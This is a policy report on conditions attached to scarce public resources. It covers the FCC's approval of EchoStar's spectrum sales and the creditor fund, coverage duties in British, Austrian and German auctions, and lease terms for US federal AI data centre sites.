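On August 26 EchoStar agreed to sell its 600 MHz and 3.45 GHz licenses to AT&T for about $23 billion. Its press release presented the deal as a step toward resolving the FCC's inquiries. On September 7 it agreed to sell the AWS-4 and H-block licenses to SpaceX for $17 billion, which brought the total to the often-quoted $40 billion. The next day Carr wrote to EchoStar that he had told his staff to dismiss VTel's petition, and he dropped both inquiries (Communications Daily's *EchoStar Expected to Get FCC OK to Pursue Spectrum Deals* (2025)). In November EchoStar added some AWS-3 licenses to the SpaceX sale, and Broadband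 Breakfast's *FCC Approves EchoStar Spectrum Sales, With Escrow Requirement* (2026) puts the new total at $42.6 billion.

The FCC never decided whether EchoStar had broken its commitments. For the 600 MHz licenses with build-out deadlines in June 2025, EchoStar had filed notices that it had finished building on some and asked for extensions on the rest. When the FCC approved the sale, it set new deadlines for AT&T and declared those filings moot.

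### What the FCC approved

Two FCC bureaus approved the sales on May 12, 2026. T-Mobile had asked the agency to cancel the 600 MHz licenses that EchoStar had not built on, or make EchoStar surrender them, to prevent "unjust enrichment". The Rural Wireless Association wanted some of them auctioned again. The objection was serious, though T-Mobile was in an awkward position to raise it, since it competes with AT&T and Dish's promise had helped it complete its own merger.

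The Wireless Bureau answered that no rule forbids the sale of unbuilt 600 MHz licenses and that EchoStar's were still active. They were active partly because the FCC had not ruled on EchoStar's filings. A pending sale is not a valid reason for an extension, but the bureau reasoned that it was setting new deadlines so that AT&T could fit the spectrum into its own network, not extending EchoStar's deadlines. The distinction appears to make little difference to people waiting for service on those frequencies.

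AT&T has to meet these tests on the 600 MHz licenses, counted from the closing of the sale in July 2026:

| Deadline | Coverage AT&T must provide | If AT&T fails |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years (2029) | 40 percent of the population under all the licenses together | Next nationwide test comes a year earlier |
| 5 years (2031) | 75 percent of the population under all the licenses together | Final test comes a year earlier |
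| 5 years (2031) | 40 percent of the population in each license area | If AT&T also misses the 75 percent test, the final test there comes two years earlier |
| 10 years (2036) | 75 percent of the population in each license area | Automatic loss of that license |

AT&T itself proposed the order's three-year and five-year tests, with the same percentages. The bureau added the ten-year test, which should force AT&T to build in the less populated parts of the country. The order therefore does not support the claim in the FCC's press release (2026) that AT&T must build "years faster than what the company originally requested". The FCC pointed out that ten years is shorter than the twelve a buyer gets after an auction, but these licenses were already nine years old. The final deadline has moved from 2025, or 2028 for some licenses, to 2036.

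T-Mobile and the Rural Wireless Association also asked for tests based on land area, and T-Mobile wanted AT&T to do drive tests. The bureau refused both requests. It explained that it had required drive tests from Dish because a new 5G network was the main benefit of the 2019 merger, whereas AT&T was only adding spectrum to its existing network. The FCC will therefore rely on AT&T's own coverage reports.

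The FCC waived the requirement to build on the ground and accepted commitments from SpaceX that it can meet with satellites, a ground network or both. The agency described the milestones as comparable to those for a ground network. Population coverage alone would be a poor test of satellite service, because satellites that pass over the whole country reach farms as easily as cities. Their main limits are how many people they can serve at once and how well the signal works indoors. The licenses go first to a trust, and the companies expect the final transfer to SpaceX around the end of November 2027.

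### The unpaid builders

Dish Wireless had rented space on towers and rooftops across the country and hired companies to install equipment and carry its traffic. Starting in September 2025, it notified thousands of these landlords and contractors that it no longer had to perform its contracts. It cited force majeure, a clause that excuses a party when an event beyond its control prevents it from performing. Dish said the event was Carr forcing its parent company to sell the spectrum.

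Dish Wireless also had little money to pay its suppliers. It owed the debts from meeting the licenses' build-out conditions, but other EchoStar subsidiaries held the licenses, so the sale proceeds went elsewhere in the group. Suppliers filed more than 200 lawsuits. Capacity's *FCC approves $40bn EchoStar spectrum sale to AT&T and SpaceX* (2026) put the unpaid tower contracts at more than $9 billion.

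The FCC responded by requiring EchoStar to put $2.4 billion, about 6 percent of the sale price, into a fund for companies that had helped build and run the network, a condition the agency had not used before. A company can file a claim once it has a final judgment, an arbitration award or a settlement, but it then gives up the right to collect on that claim from EchoStar in any other way. The trustee first pays claims of up to $100,000, then bills that were already due and the cost of taking equipment down. It pays claims for future rent only after five years. Any money left over returns to EchoStar. EchoStar called the condition "unprecedented" and "involuntary", according to Fierce Network's *FCC gives conditional OK to EchoStar's spectrum sales to AT&T, SpaceX*.

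On June 30, 2026, Dish Wireless and Dish DBS, the satellite television business, filed for bankruptcy in Texas. Law360's *DISH Hits Ch. 11 With $14B In Debt* reported that the television companies planned to pay down debt with money from the delayed AT&T sale. The sale closed in July, and EchoStar put the money into the fund on July 28.

By then the largest potential claim on the fund came from within the group. Dish Wireless had paid for the network mainly with a loan from another EchoStar subsidiary, and $8.8 billion of it was outstanding. EchoStar's companies had assigned this claim to a trust for certain Dish DBS bondholders, and they told the bankruptcy court that the trust might collect from the fund. The suppliers were seeking more than $7 billion. If all their claims were valid and shared the fund equally, they would get about 34 cents on the dollar. With the loan included, that falls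 to about 15 cents:

2.4 ÷ 7 ≈ 0.34  and  2.4 ÷ (7 + 8.8) ≈ 0.15

The committee for Dish's unsecured creditors added that any payment on the loan would reduce what EchoStar owed the bondholders, so part of the fund would in effect have gone back to EchoStar.

The Wireless Bureau ruled on July 30 that the fund could not pay the loan, and changed the terms to exclude all claims by EchoStar's own companies. EchoStar's head of government affairs, Jeffrey Blum, objected on September 1. He argued that the fund covered debts "in connection with or related to" the network, and that the bureau was rewriting a negotiated agreement (Neenan (2026), in *EchoStar Says Subsidiaries Should be Able to Draw on FCC Trust*). EchoStar has the weaker case. The May order describes the fund's purpose broadly, but its definition of a valid claim is narrower, covering money owed for construction, operation, goods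 and services. The bureau had also reserved the power to change how the trustee decides claims.

A judge approved Dish DBS's bankruptcy plan on September 29. Law360's *Dish DBS Gets OK To Cut $4.75B In Debt* puts the debt reduction at $4.75 billion, while SatNews' *EchoStar's DISH DBS Exits Chapter 11 Reorganization Following $4.35 Billion Debt Reduction* (2026) puts it at $4.35 billion. The separate Dish Wireless case had stopped on September 14 for talks with the tower companies, and the judge later extended their mediation to November 18, according to *Dish Bankruptcy Mediation Extended Two Weeks* (Neenan, 2026).

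On that day American Tower, one of the largest tower owners, agreed to accept $525 million of the $2 billion it had sought, or about 26 cents on the dollar. Crown Castle, which wants $3.5 billion, had made little progress (Neenan 2026, *Dish to Settle With American Tower for $525 Million*). At the same rate, Crown Castle would receive about $0.9 billion, so the fund could pay both companies. The fund would pay American Tower by December 31 (Jacobson 2026, *Dish/EchoStar Ready To Ink Huge American Tower Settlement Over Lease Payments*). The FCC still had to agree, probably because much of American Tower's claim is for future rent, which the fund would otherwise not pay for years.

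### The end of the commitment

Dish had made its promise to the FCC and also to the Justice Department, which insisted on the network in 2019 as part of a court-supervised settlement. In July 2026 a federal judge in Washington released Dish from the commitment to build and run a nationwide network, as Law360's *Dish Freed From 5G Network Commitment* reported. The Justice Department had requested the release.

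Boost's customers still have service. EchoStar had about 7.5 million subscribers at the end of 2025, slightly more than a year earlier. Their phones connect through AT&T's towers, while EchoStar keeps its own core network, the central system that identifies customers and routes their traffic. EchoStar can keep this arrangement until the end of 2035, and its chief operating officer told the FCC that AT&T's rates are lower than the cost of using EchoStar's own network. If so, customers may well get better service for less. But EchoStar now relies on a competitor for its most important input, and nothing guarantees AT&T's terms after 2035.

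### Did the threat work?

Carr presents the sales as a success because they moved valuable, idle spectrum to companies with the money and motive to use it. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a policy institute, also supported both deals. The best evidence for this view comes from the 3.45 GHz band, which EchoStar had left unused since buying it. AT&T leased the spectrum while the sale was pending and switched it on at nearly 23,000 sites within weeks, mostly by reprogramming radios it already had. AT&T reported that download speeds rose by up to 80 percent.

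However, EchoStar had not missed a deadline on that band, since the first one was not due until 2026. The dispute was about the other bands, where the benefits are still to come. AT&T had no 600 MHz equipment when it bought those licenses, and its first build-out test is in 2029. SpaceX's application for its new satellite system was still pending when the FCC approved the sale. EchoStar planned to switch off its own radio network before the AT&T sale closed, so the FCC had to waive its rule that a license ends after 180 days without service. The campaign against idle spectrum has therefore probably caused parts of the 600 MHz band to go unused for some years.

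Carr's account also helps Dish in court. If the FCC's threat caused the sales, Dish has a stronger argument that an outside force kept it from honoring its contracts. The suppliers can answer that EchoStar chose to sell for $42.6 billion instead of defending its licenses, and that the FCC never revoked any.

Critics of the sales make two separate complaints. One is that EchoStar profited from failing to finish. A rough calculation, using what Dish paid for the licenses and a 7 percent annual return on that money, suggests that this is only partly right:

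| Licenses sold | Dish paid | Same money with 7 percent a year, by 2025 | Agreed price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 MHz and 3.45 GHz, to AT&T | $13.5 billion | About $20 billion | $23 billion |
| AWS-4 and H block, to SpaceX | About $4.5 billion | About $10.5 billion | $17 billion |

Dish gained about $9.5 billion on the licenses after its cost of capital. More than half of that came from the SpaceX sale, which includes the band Dish had never bid for as a mobile license. But Dish also spent $13 billion on a network it then abandoned. EchoStar reported an operating loss of about $17.7 billion for 2025. Dish's gains came from holding spectrum rather than building on it, which is a bad lesson for the next licensee, although Dish would probably have lost some of the licenses much earlier if it had built nothing.

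EchoStar did better by selling the licenses than it would have by losing them. The Treasury received no share of the sales. If the FCC had asked for a fifth of the proceeds, as it did from Straight Path, the Treasury would have received about $8.5 billion. As with Straight Path, revoking the licenses and selling them again could have raised more but risked years in court, where EchoStar could have pointed to the extension the FCC granted it in 2024.

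The other complaint is that the public lost a competitor. Public Knowledge and the Open Technology Institute made this argument against the AT&T sale, which ended the only attempt at a fourth nationwide network. They viewed the SpaceX sale more favorably, because satellites could reach places without coverage and the spectrum would not go to one of the three big carriers. The FCC replied that EchoStar had never played a significant role in the market and already relied mostly on other companies' networks. It also noted that wireless service prices had fallen 3.6 percent in the year to March 2026.

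The FCC is right that losing a carrier with 1 percent of the market has little immediate effect, but one year of prices from before the sale closed cannot show the later effects. Under the 2019 plan, the government let four national carriers become three, expecting Dish to restore the fourth. Dish's small share shows how far that plan had failed, so it is a weak reason to treat the plan's end as harmless. SpaceX may yet become a rival to the big carriers, as the FCC hopes, but it has not promised to replace Sprint. T-Mobile, which gained the most from the 2019 settlement, keeps Sprint's customers and spectrum whether or not a new fourth carrier emerges.

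## Coverage and access duties in European auctions

Britain, Germany and Austria have each put coverage duties into a spectrum auction differently. In 2013, Britain attached a coverage duty to one lot and sold similar lots without it. The duty seems to have cost little, and the buyer met it. In 2019, Germany gave every winner coverage duties, with an easier schedule for a newcomer, but required network operators only to negotiate with companies that wanted wholesale access. The newcomer missed its first target, and a court found the auction rules unlawful. In 2020, Austria let operators cover extra villages in return for a lower price. It obtained promises to cover 1,702 poorly served communities and has penalized operators for missing some of them.

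### The British lot with a duty

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, auctioned 4G frequencies at 800 MHz and 2.6 GHz in early 2013. Ofcom wanted to keep at least four national networks in the market and, subject to that, to sell the spectrum to the companies that valued it most, according to the National Audit Office's *4G radio spectrum auction* (2015). Only one of the five 800 MHz lots carried a coverage duty. O2, Telefónica's British mobile company, bought that lot for £550 million, according to Ofcom's *Award of the 800 MHz and 2.6 GHz spectrum bands* (2013).

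The lot was 2×10 MHz (10 MHz in each direction). By the end of 2017, O2 had to offer at least 2 megabits per second indoors to 98 percent of the UK population and to at least 95 percent in each of England, Wales, Scotland and Northern Ireland. The target for each nation mattered because Northern Ireland has only about 3 percent of the UK population, so O2 could otherwise have reached 98 percent of the UK while leaving out about two-thirds of the people there.

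Three other companies bought 800 MHz spectrum without the duty in the same auction. Ofcom's *Annual licence fees for 900 MHz and 1800 MHz spectrum* gives the figures for a comparison:

| Winner | Spectrum at 800 MHz | Coverage duty | Reserve price | Price | Price per MHz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O2 | 2×10 MHz | Yes | £250m | £550m | £27.5m |
| Vodafone | 2×10 MHz | No | £450m | £542m to £609m | £27.1m to £30.4m |
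| EE | 2×5 MHz | No | £225m | £225m | £22.5m |
| Three | 2×5 MHz | No | £225m | £225m | £22.5m |

Vodafone's price is a range because Vodafone paid a single sum for a package that included 2.6 GHz spectrum, and Ofcom found several ways to divide that sum.

O2 paid more per megahertz than EE and Three, although its lot was the only one with a duty. But EE and Three paid the reserve price for their 800 MHz lots, so their prices are weak evidence of what the spectrum was worth. Ofcom calculated that, without reserve prices, the other bidders would have paid £25 million for EE's lot and £384 million for Three's, even though both were the same size in the same band. The results differ so much because each calculation leaves out a different company's bids.

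Vodafone is the better comparison, since it bought the same amount of spectrum as O2. Depending on how Ofcom divides Vodafone's payment, O2 paid between £8 million more and £59 million less.

Even this comparison is imperfect because of how the auction set prices. Each winner paid the value of the highest losing bids for its spectrum, or the reserve price if that was higher. To find O2's price, the auction software worked out what the other companies would have won if O2 had stayed away:

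- Vodafone would have taken O2's lot in place of its own two and given up a small lot at 2.6 GHz, which lowers the total by £33 million.
- EE would have taken one of the lots Vodafone left and given up some 2.6 GHz spectrum, which adds £310.5 million.
- The other lot would have gone unsold, which adds its reserve price of £225 million.
- Three would have gained two lots at 2.6 GHz, one that EE gave up and one from a subsidiary of BT, which adds £100 million.
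- The BT subsidiary would have taken the small lot that Vodafone gave up in place of its own, which lowers the total by £52.5 million.

These amounts come to £550 million, and about 41 percent of that is a reserve price Ofcom had chosen, not a rival's bid.

### What the duty was worth to bidders

The losing bids measure the duty's effect on the spectrum's value more directly than the prices do. Vodafone bid for two packages that differed only in that one contained O2's lot, which carried the duty, and the other contained two lots without it. Its bid for the first package was £33 million below its winning bid, and its bid for the second was £2 million below. Vodafone therefore valued the spectrum about £31 million less with the duty, roughly 6 percent of what O2 paid. The C block's discount was far larger, at 34 to 40 percent, but it also reflected weak competition.

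O2 bid £1,000 less for the spectrum without the duty than for the lot that carried it. If it had expected the duty to be expensive, it should have bid much more for the unrestricted spectrum. O2 may already have planned to cover 98 percent of the population, or its bids may have been partly tactical. Telefónica later told Ofcom that certain bids in this auction must have been "placed for strategic purposes", and it had placed some bids of that kind itself.

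Ofcom's reserve prices allowed a much larger discount. The lot with the duty started £200 million below the combined reserve price of two unrestricted lots, which was £450 million. Competition removed most or all of that difference. If O2 had made the only serious bid, the public could have given up £200 million for a duty that Vodafone valued at about £31 million.

The duty probably cost little because competition was pushing operators in the same direction. ISPreview, a British trade publication, reported that EE, Three and Vodafone intended to match O2's 98 percent indoor coverage, though their licenses did not require it. Such statements are easy to make, and ISPreview's *O2 and Vodafone UK to Miss 98 Percent UK 4G Coverage Target* (2015) reported that Vodafone and O2 were behind schedule. Still, a carrier that expects its rivals to reach nearly everyone has a commercial reason to do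 the same.

The requirement was also fairly easy to meet. O2 had to provide 2 megabits per second only when the network was "lightly loaded", and it could use any of its frequencies. ISPreview called the requirements "pretty weak" and noted that O2 could probably meet its 4G obligation in some areas with older 3G equipment.

### How Ofcom checked O2

Ofcom tested the duty with a computer model, which it had first published in November 2012, before the auction. O2 supplied the position, height, direction and power of the antennas at each of its sites. According to Ofcom's *4G Coverage Obligation Notice of Compliance Verification Methodology* (2017), the model then took these steps for each place where people live:

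1. It found the 20 nearest base stations on a given frequency and predicted their signals from the terrain and buildings in between.
2. It subtracted the loss from passing into a building. At 800 MHz the loss was 13.2 decibels, which leaves about a twentieth of the signal.
3. It repeated the calculation many times with random variations. If the signal was good enough for 2 megabits per second in at least 90 percent of the runs, everyone living there counted as covered.
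4. If one frequency failed, it tried O2's others.

Publishing the test in advance let bidders estimate the duty's cost, which the D block's bidders could not do. But the model assumes only one person is using each cell. If ten people with equally poor reception download at once in a cell that barely passes, each gets about a tenth of the required speed, so a household could count as covered and still have slow service every evening.

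Ofcom revised the model five weeks before the deadline. Among other changes, it added the settings needed to count 3G service, as ISPreview had expected.

In *O2's data coverage obligation*, Marnick (2018), then Ofcom's spectrum director, told O2 on March 9, 2018, that it had met the obligation. Ofcom had checked the data O2 supplied in January and run additional tests to see where the data came from. This is more checking than the FCC usually does with a construction report, and Ofcom finished less than ten weeks after the deadline. O2 still has to maintain the coverage.

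An earlier case suggests how Ofcom might have responded if O2 had failed. Vodafone had missed its duty to cover 90 percent of the population with 3G, so Ofcom agreed on a plan with it to reach the target by the end of 2013. Vodafone upgraded 129 sites just before that date, and Ofcom took no further action, according to ITPro's *Vodafone dodges Ofcom fine over 3G coverage targets*. Ofcom did not fine Vodafone, even though its customers got the coverage late.

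### How Austria bought coverage village by village

Ofcom chose the coverage target and let bidders set the price. Austria's regulators let bidders set the price and also decide how much coverage to sell. The Telekom-Control-Kommission, which awards the country's spectrum, and RTR, the regulatory agency that helps it, had identified 2,100 "cadastral communities" (units of the land register, often single villages) with poor mobile coverage.

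In the 2020 auction of frequencies at 700, 1500 and 2100 MHz, every buyer had some general coverage duties, but the duty to serve a particular village fell on only one operator. Takon argued in a report on the auction's design that this avoids building duplicate networks in the most expensive places. However, residents may have only one good network to choose from.

GSMA's *Spectrum Licensing Best Practice Austria* (2025), from the mobile industry's trade association, describes how the regulators assigned the villages:

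1. They divided the 2,100 communities into six lists of 350 and attached one list to each of the six lots at 700 MHz.
2. The winner of a lot had to choose 150 communities from its list. The six lots therefore brought 900 commitments.
3. After the spectrum sale, each winner could offer to cover some of the remaining 1,200 in return for a discount. It submitted sealed offers, each naming a number of communities and the discount it wanted for them.
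4. The regulators accepted one offer from each company. They chose the combination that covered the most communities without exceeding a maximum discount, which they kept secret.
5. The companies then picked their extra communities, first come, first served.

Letting winners choose 150 communities out of 350 made the lots easier to sell, because a village that is expensive for one operator may be cheap for another with a tower nearby. It also meant that the villages hardest to cover were likely to be left over. Step 2 limited this problem because 600 of the 900 communities tied to the lots had to be places with very poor coverage (Steinmaurer 2020, *5G-Auktion macht nahezu flächendeckende Mobilfunk-Breitbandversorgung in Zukunft möglich*).

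A hypothetical example shows how the discount auction works. Suppose the secret maximum is €30 million and two companies make these offers:

| Company | Smaller offer | Larger offer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 200 communities for €8m | 400 communities for €20m |
| B | 150 communities for €9m | 300 communities for €22m |

The two larger offers together cost €42 million, which is too much. The regulators accept A's larger offer and B's smaller one, which together cover 550 communities for €29 million. A's smaller offer and B's larger one would cover 500 for €30 million.

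Suppose A had asked for €22 million to cover its 400 communities. The first combination would cost €31 million and exceed the maximum, so the regulators would accept the second. A would get an €8 million discount for 200 communities instead of a larger discount for 400. Since A knows neither the maximum nor B's offers, it has a reason to ask for little more than the coverage will cost.

### What Austria paid

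The auction ended in September 2020 after 60 rounds, and the three national operators took on 1,702 communities. Subtracting the 150 for each 700 MHz lot from the totals in RTR's *Auction results* shows how many each company took on for a discount:

| Operator | Tied to 700 MHz lots | Taken on for a discount | Total | Price after discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0 | 349 | 349 | €65.6m |
| Hutchison | 300 | 438 | 738 | €49.6m |
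| T-Mobile | 600 | 15 | 615 | €86.7m |
| All three | 900 | 802 | 1,702 | €201.9m |

A1 bought no 700 MHz spectrum, so all its community coverage commitments came from the discount auction. T-Mobile took on hardly any extra communities, perhaps because it already had 600 to cover. No bidder took on the remaining 398.

These prices are net of the discounts, but the minimum bids help to estimate how large the discounts were. 5G Observatory's *National 5G Strategies* reports that the regulators had lowered the minimum bids by €55 million, to a total of €239.3 million. The companies bought every block, so before discounts they must have owed at least that much, unless the regulators lowered the minimums again when they postponed the auction from April. The discounts therefore came to at least

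€239.3 million − €201.9 million = €37.4 million

or about €46,600 for each of the 802 extra communities. The true figure is higher if bidding pushed any price above the minimum.

This price covers only the extra communities. Covering the 900 communities tied to the 700 MHz lots also cost the operators money, and bidders presumably offered less because of them, as they would for an American build-out requirement. The auction results don't show that reduction. Steinmaurer, who headed RTR's telecommunications division, said that auction revenue, high or low, had never been a goal.

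### What Austria has received

The operator must meet three coverage tests in each community. It must provide download speeds of 30 megabits per second to 95 percent of residents and across 90 percent of the built-up area, and 10 megabits per second across 75 percent of a wider area that includes land suitable for settlement. Together, the tests prevent an operator from covering the village center but not the surrounding farms, which a population test alone might allow.

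In Austria, testers check coverage by dividing a community into small grid cells, measuring data speeds on the spot and calculating the share of cells that pass, according to RTR's *TK 04/2025* (2025). Measuring every cell would be expensive, so RTR uses computer simulations to plan the work and then tests critical points and samples.

The operators' deadlines are spread over five years:

| Deadline | Communities due |
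|---|---|
| Second half of 2022 | 185 |
| 2023 | 520 |
| 2024 | 25 |
| End of 2025 | 831 |
| End of 2027 | 141 |

According to GSMA, operators had covered 713 communities by October 2024, close to the 730 due by the end of that year. The regulators' measurements show that some of this coverage came late. The penalty is €40,000 for each missed community. The Telekom-Control-Kommission charged an operator €560,000 for 14 communities in one decision, and in three others it charged €400,000 for ten, €120,000 for three and €80,000 for two.

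The commission blacked out the operators' names, but some can be identified from the details. The operator in the two largest cases had bought spectrum at 1500 and 2100 MHz but none at 700 MHz, which fits only A1. Both cases belong to the proceeding on the 2022 deadlines, by which A1 had to cover 113 communities. It therefore missed at least 24 of them, or about one in five, despite having received a discount for each.

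Enforcement was slow. The Telekom-Control-Kommission began checking the 2022 deadlines in June of that year and held a trial measurement in December 2023 at one operator's suggestion. At a hearing in April 2024, that operator blamed problems with site searches, leases, building permits, nature conservation and aviation rules. The commission fined it €400,000 in August 2024 for failing to meet its coverage duty in some Upper Austrian communities.

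GSMA blames part of the delay on ambiguous rules for measuring coverage. RTR responds that the commission's award decision set out the method, including that testers measure speeds under load. Bidders can allow for a strict test if they know about it, but any real ambiguity would have made the discount harder to calculate. GSMA has a stronger point about the villages, as it understands that nobody told them they were on the list, and some resisted new masts. RTR now sends experts to local meetings. In November 2025, residents of Desselbrunn, a municipality of almost 2,000 people, filled the parish hall to discuss a planned mast and stayed until about 11 p.m.

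The low penalty is a weakness in the design. An operator that received the average discount of at least €46,600 for a village and then paid €40,000 for not covering it would be at least €6,600 ahead without having built anything. RTR planned to test the penalized communities again from early 2026, together with the 831 that had just come due. If the commission can charge the penalty again after each failed test, two failures would cost €80,000, and the operator would lose money on the average village unless the true average discount is at least that high. A simple fix would be to set the penalty above the discount.

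### Coverage and wholesale access in Germany

Germany's 2019 auction raised far more than Austria's. Over 52 days and 497 rounds, four companies bought 420 MHz for about €6.5 billion, according to *Spectrum auction comes to an end* (2019) by the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator for telecommunications and other networks. The regulator attached coverage duties to all the licenses. Three of the winners, Telekom, Vodafone and Telefónica, already ran national networks. The fourth, Drillisch, belonged to the same group as 1&1, whose name it later took, and had sold mobile service over other companies' networks.

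The regulator gave 1&1, a newcomer, a lighter build-out schedule because it had no towers. Equal duties would have cost it much more than its rivals and might have kept it out of the auction. Its first target was 1,000 5G sites by the end of 2022, but it had only a handful in operation by then, and the regulator opened proceedings that could lead to a fine. Like Dish, 1&1 was supposed to bring more competition to a market with three strong networks, and depended on a competitor's network while it built its own.

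The regulator did less for companies that did not buy spectrum. Service providers, which buy capacity from network operators and resell it under their own brands, wanted the regulator to require operators to give them access to 5G. The regulator only required operators to negotiate with them.

The operators argued that they had paid for the spectrum and the towers, so forced access would let others profit without sharing the risk and would discourage construction. They also argued that competition already gave them a reason to sell spare capacity. Service providers replied that the operators compete with them for customers and can delay talks, set high prices or reserve the fastest service for their own brands.

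Which side is right depends on how much a service provider would lower retail prices. Suppose three similar operators each earn €12 a month from each of their own customers and €7 from each customer of a service provider that uses their network. If all three refuse the service provider, each can expect to win a third of the customers it would have served, worth an average of €4 per customer. An operator that grants access earns €7 instead, a gain of €3, as the operators' argument suggests. But suppose the provider's low prices also force the operator to take €1 off the bills of ten existing customers for every customer the provider gains. The operator would then lose €10 to gain €3, so it would refuse.

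A duty to negotiate does not change these figures, because an operator can negotiate and still make an offer that no service provider can afford. A stronger rule would need a price limit or someone to settle disputes, and bidders would then lower their bids by the expected cost. The same issue arose in 2007, when Google asked the FCC to require wholesale access to the C block and the FCC refused.

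### The Cologne ruling and the 2025 extension

Two companies seeking access, freenet and EWE TEL, challenged the rules in court. In August 2024, the Administrative Court in Cologne found the regulator's decision unlawful, partly because the federal transport ministry had interfered when the regulator should have decided independently. The court ordered the regulator to reconsider the companies' request. The ruling concerned how the regulator had reached its decision, so it did not give service providers a right to 5G access. Any new rule would come years after the auction. The winners had bid on the understanding that they only had to negotiate, so they could object to a stricter duty.

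On March 24, 2025, the regulator extended the expiring licenses at 800, 1800 and 2600 MHz for five years instead of auctioning them. It plans a competitive award later. In return for the extension, the operators must cover 99.5 percent of the country's land with at least 50 megabits per second from 2030. The target is based on land area, like the one for the A and B blocks in the American 700 MHz auction.

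The Bundesnetzagentur again left wholesale access to negotiation, but it now monitors the results. An order it published in June 2026 sets out how it will carry out a reporting duty on wholesale access and assess competition in the mobile market (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). Regular reports could show whether operators make serious offers, which outsiders can't otherwise see.

As with Austria's discount, the government gives up revenue in return for coverage under the extension. But Austria's operators had to compete for the discount, while the German regulator set the terms for companies that already held the licenses, so no bids show what the spectrum would have sold for or how much the coverage will cost. The extension also denied 1&1 the chance to bid for the 800 MHz frequencies, whose signals travel far and would have helped it cover the countryside.

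## Conditions attached to AI data centers and chips

No government is known to auction computing capacity or to issue rights to a fixed amount of it, the way the FCC does for frequencies. Singapore comes closest. It limits data center growth because land and power are scarce, and in 2023 it provisionally awarded four applicants permission to build about 80 megawatts in total. It judged applicants' plans on energy efficiency and economic benefit instead of taking bids. The United States attaches conditions to what a data center needs: federal land, a grid connection and, for buyers abroad, American chips.

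### The lease terms of January 2025

In his last week in office, President Biden ordered the Defense and Energy Departments to find federal sites for "frontier" AI data centers, which can train models at or near the state of the art (*Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure*, Federal Register, 2025). The departments were to choose among competing proposals by 16 criteria, including financing, security, and whether the applicant already had a federal site. The winner would pay fair market value for the land, so price would not determine who won.

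The order told the departments to write these terms into the leases:

- Construction: a target of starting by January 1, 2026, and running at full capacity by December 31, 2027.
- Power: enough new clean generation to match the data center's use hour by hour.
- Costs: the company pays for everything, including environmental reviews, new power lines and the eventual removal of the buildings.
- Security: federal standards for protecting the site and the model weights (the numbers a model learns in training).
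- Testing: an agreement with the government's AI Safety Institute to study the risks of models developed or run there.
- Government use: access to those models for national security, on terms at least as good as market rates.
- Access for small companies: a plan to offer spare computing power to startups and small firms "on nondiscriminatory terms".
- Chips: an appropriate share of advanced chips made in the United States, or a plan to qualify such chips for use.

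The duty to serve small companies was weaker than it sounds because it covered only computing power that the operator had not dedicated to frontier training or allocated under another term, and the operator would largely decide how much was left. A company with 100,000 chips that assigned 95,000 to training would have had to plan for sharing at most 5,000, and it could have reduced that number to zero by training a larger model. The order also set no price limit, so an operator could have charged more than startups could afford.

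The order left enforcement mostly unspecified. The construction dates were targets, and the order called for penalties only in separate regulations on protecting computing hardware. It had no procedure for checking whether an operator offered its spare capacity. The two departments could also leave out any term they judged did not serve national defense, national security or the public interest. The owner of a data center and its operator could be different companies, but the order had no rule on selling a lease.

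None of these terms had a chance to work. The departments were supposed to announce winners by June 30, 2025. In July, President Trump revoked the order with a new one (Federal Register, 2025) that told agencies to support qualifying data center projects with loans, grants, tax incentives and purchase agreements. On July 24, the Department of Energy's *DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development* (2025) named four sites for leasing, but the department had not yet asked for proposals.

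### The Energy Department's offers

The department invited proposals for the four sites that autumn. All four have a nuclear history, and the department said it would favor innovative power sources such as nuclear and geothermal plants. It offered no funding. Perkins Coie's *Department Of Energy Solicits Proposals For AI Data Centers And Co-located Power* (2025) describes the land as offered "as is, where is", with the company responsible for building, running and dismantling the project.

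At Idaho National Laboratory, companies also had to find their own electricity, water rights and fiber connection, according to Hogan Lovells' *DOE opens the door to AI data centers and energy projects*. The Department of Energy set no minimum size there.

*DOE Opportunity to Lease INL Land for AI Data Centers* (McDonald, Greenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes three lease periods for the Idaho site. A company would have 6 to 18 months for design, permits and financing, then one or two years for construction, then at least ten years of operation, with renewal after a formal review. Rent would be mainly in cash, although a company could offer payment in kind, such as computing resources. According to Perkins Coie, the department expected the same periods for data centers at all four sites.

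These periods are less strict than a construction deadline in a spectrum license. The department asked applicants to show an "aggressive, yet achievable" schedule and planned to negotiate each side's rights and duties in the lease after choosing a company. Neither law firm's account of the terms mentions a standard penalty for delay or a standard rule on selling the lease. The department, as landlord, would therefore negotiate the deadlines, check whether the company met them and decide whether to excuse a missed one.

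| Site | Land on offer | Proposals due | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho National Laboratory | About 44,000 acres given priority | November 7, 2025 | Selection expected by December 19, 2025; no announcement readily available |
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | 245 acres in two tracts | December 1, 2025 | Department turned down the proposals for now |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | 250 to 450 acres | Early December 2025 | Amentum chosen in July 2026 to negotiate a lease |
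| Paducah, Kentucky | About 785 acres | January 30, 2026 | Brookfield chosen in July 2026; lease not yet complete in late August |

Pounds reports in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* that a Department of Energy spokesman said the department would concentrate on completing leases at Paducah and at Portsmouth, Ohio. The spokesman gave no other reason for scaling back at Oak Ridge, and the department has not ruled out data centers there later.

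The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Energy Department, chose the engineering contractor Amentum to negotiate a phased lease at its Savannah River site. The lease would cover a one-gigawatt data center and about two gigawatts of generation, first from natural gas and later from nuclear power. NNSA (2026) stressed that this was not a final award. NucNet reported that Amentum gave no financial terms or completion date.

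Paducah has the most detailed plan. The investment firm Brookfield would develop and run a 1.8-gigawatt campus, and NextEra Energy would build two gigawatts of gas-fired generation and up to 2.6 gigawatts of battery storage, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026). Private investors would put in more than $100 billion. Kentucky's utility regulator still had to approve the agreement to supply the power.

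The department expects construction at Paducah to finish in 2031. The standard periods it had suggested for a data center, counted from when it chose Brookfield in July 2026, would end between January 2028 and January 2030, at least a year earlier. Parts of the campus may open before 2031, and the power plants follow a separate schedule.

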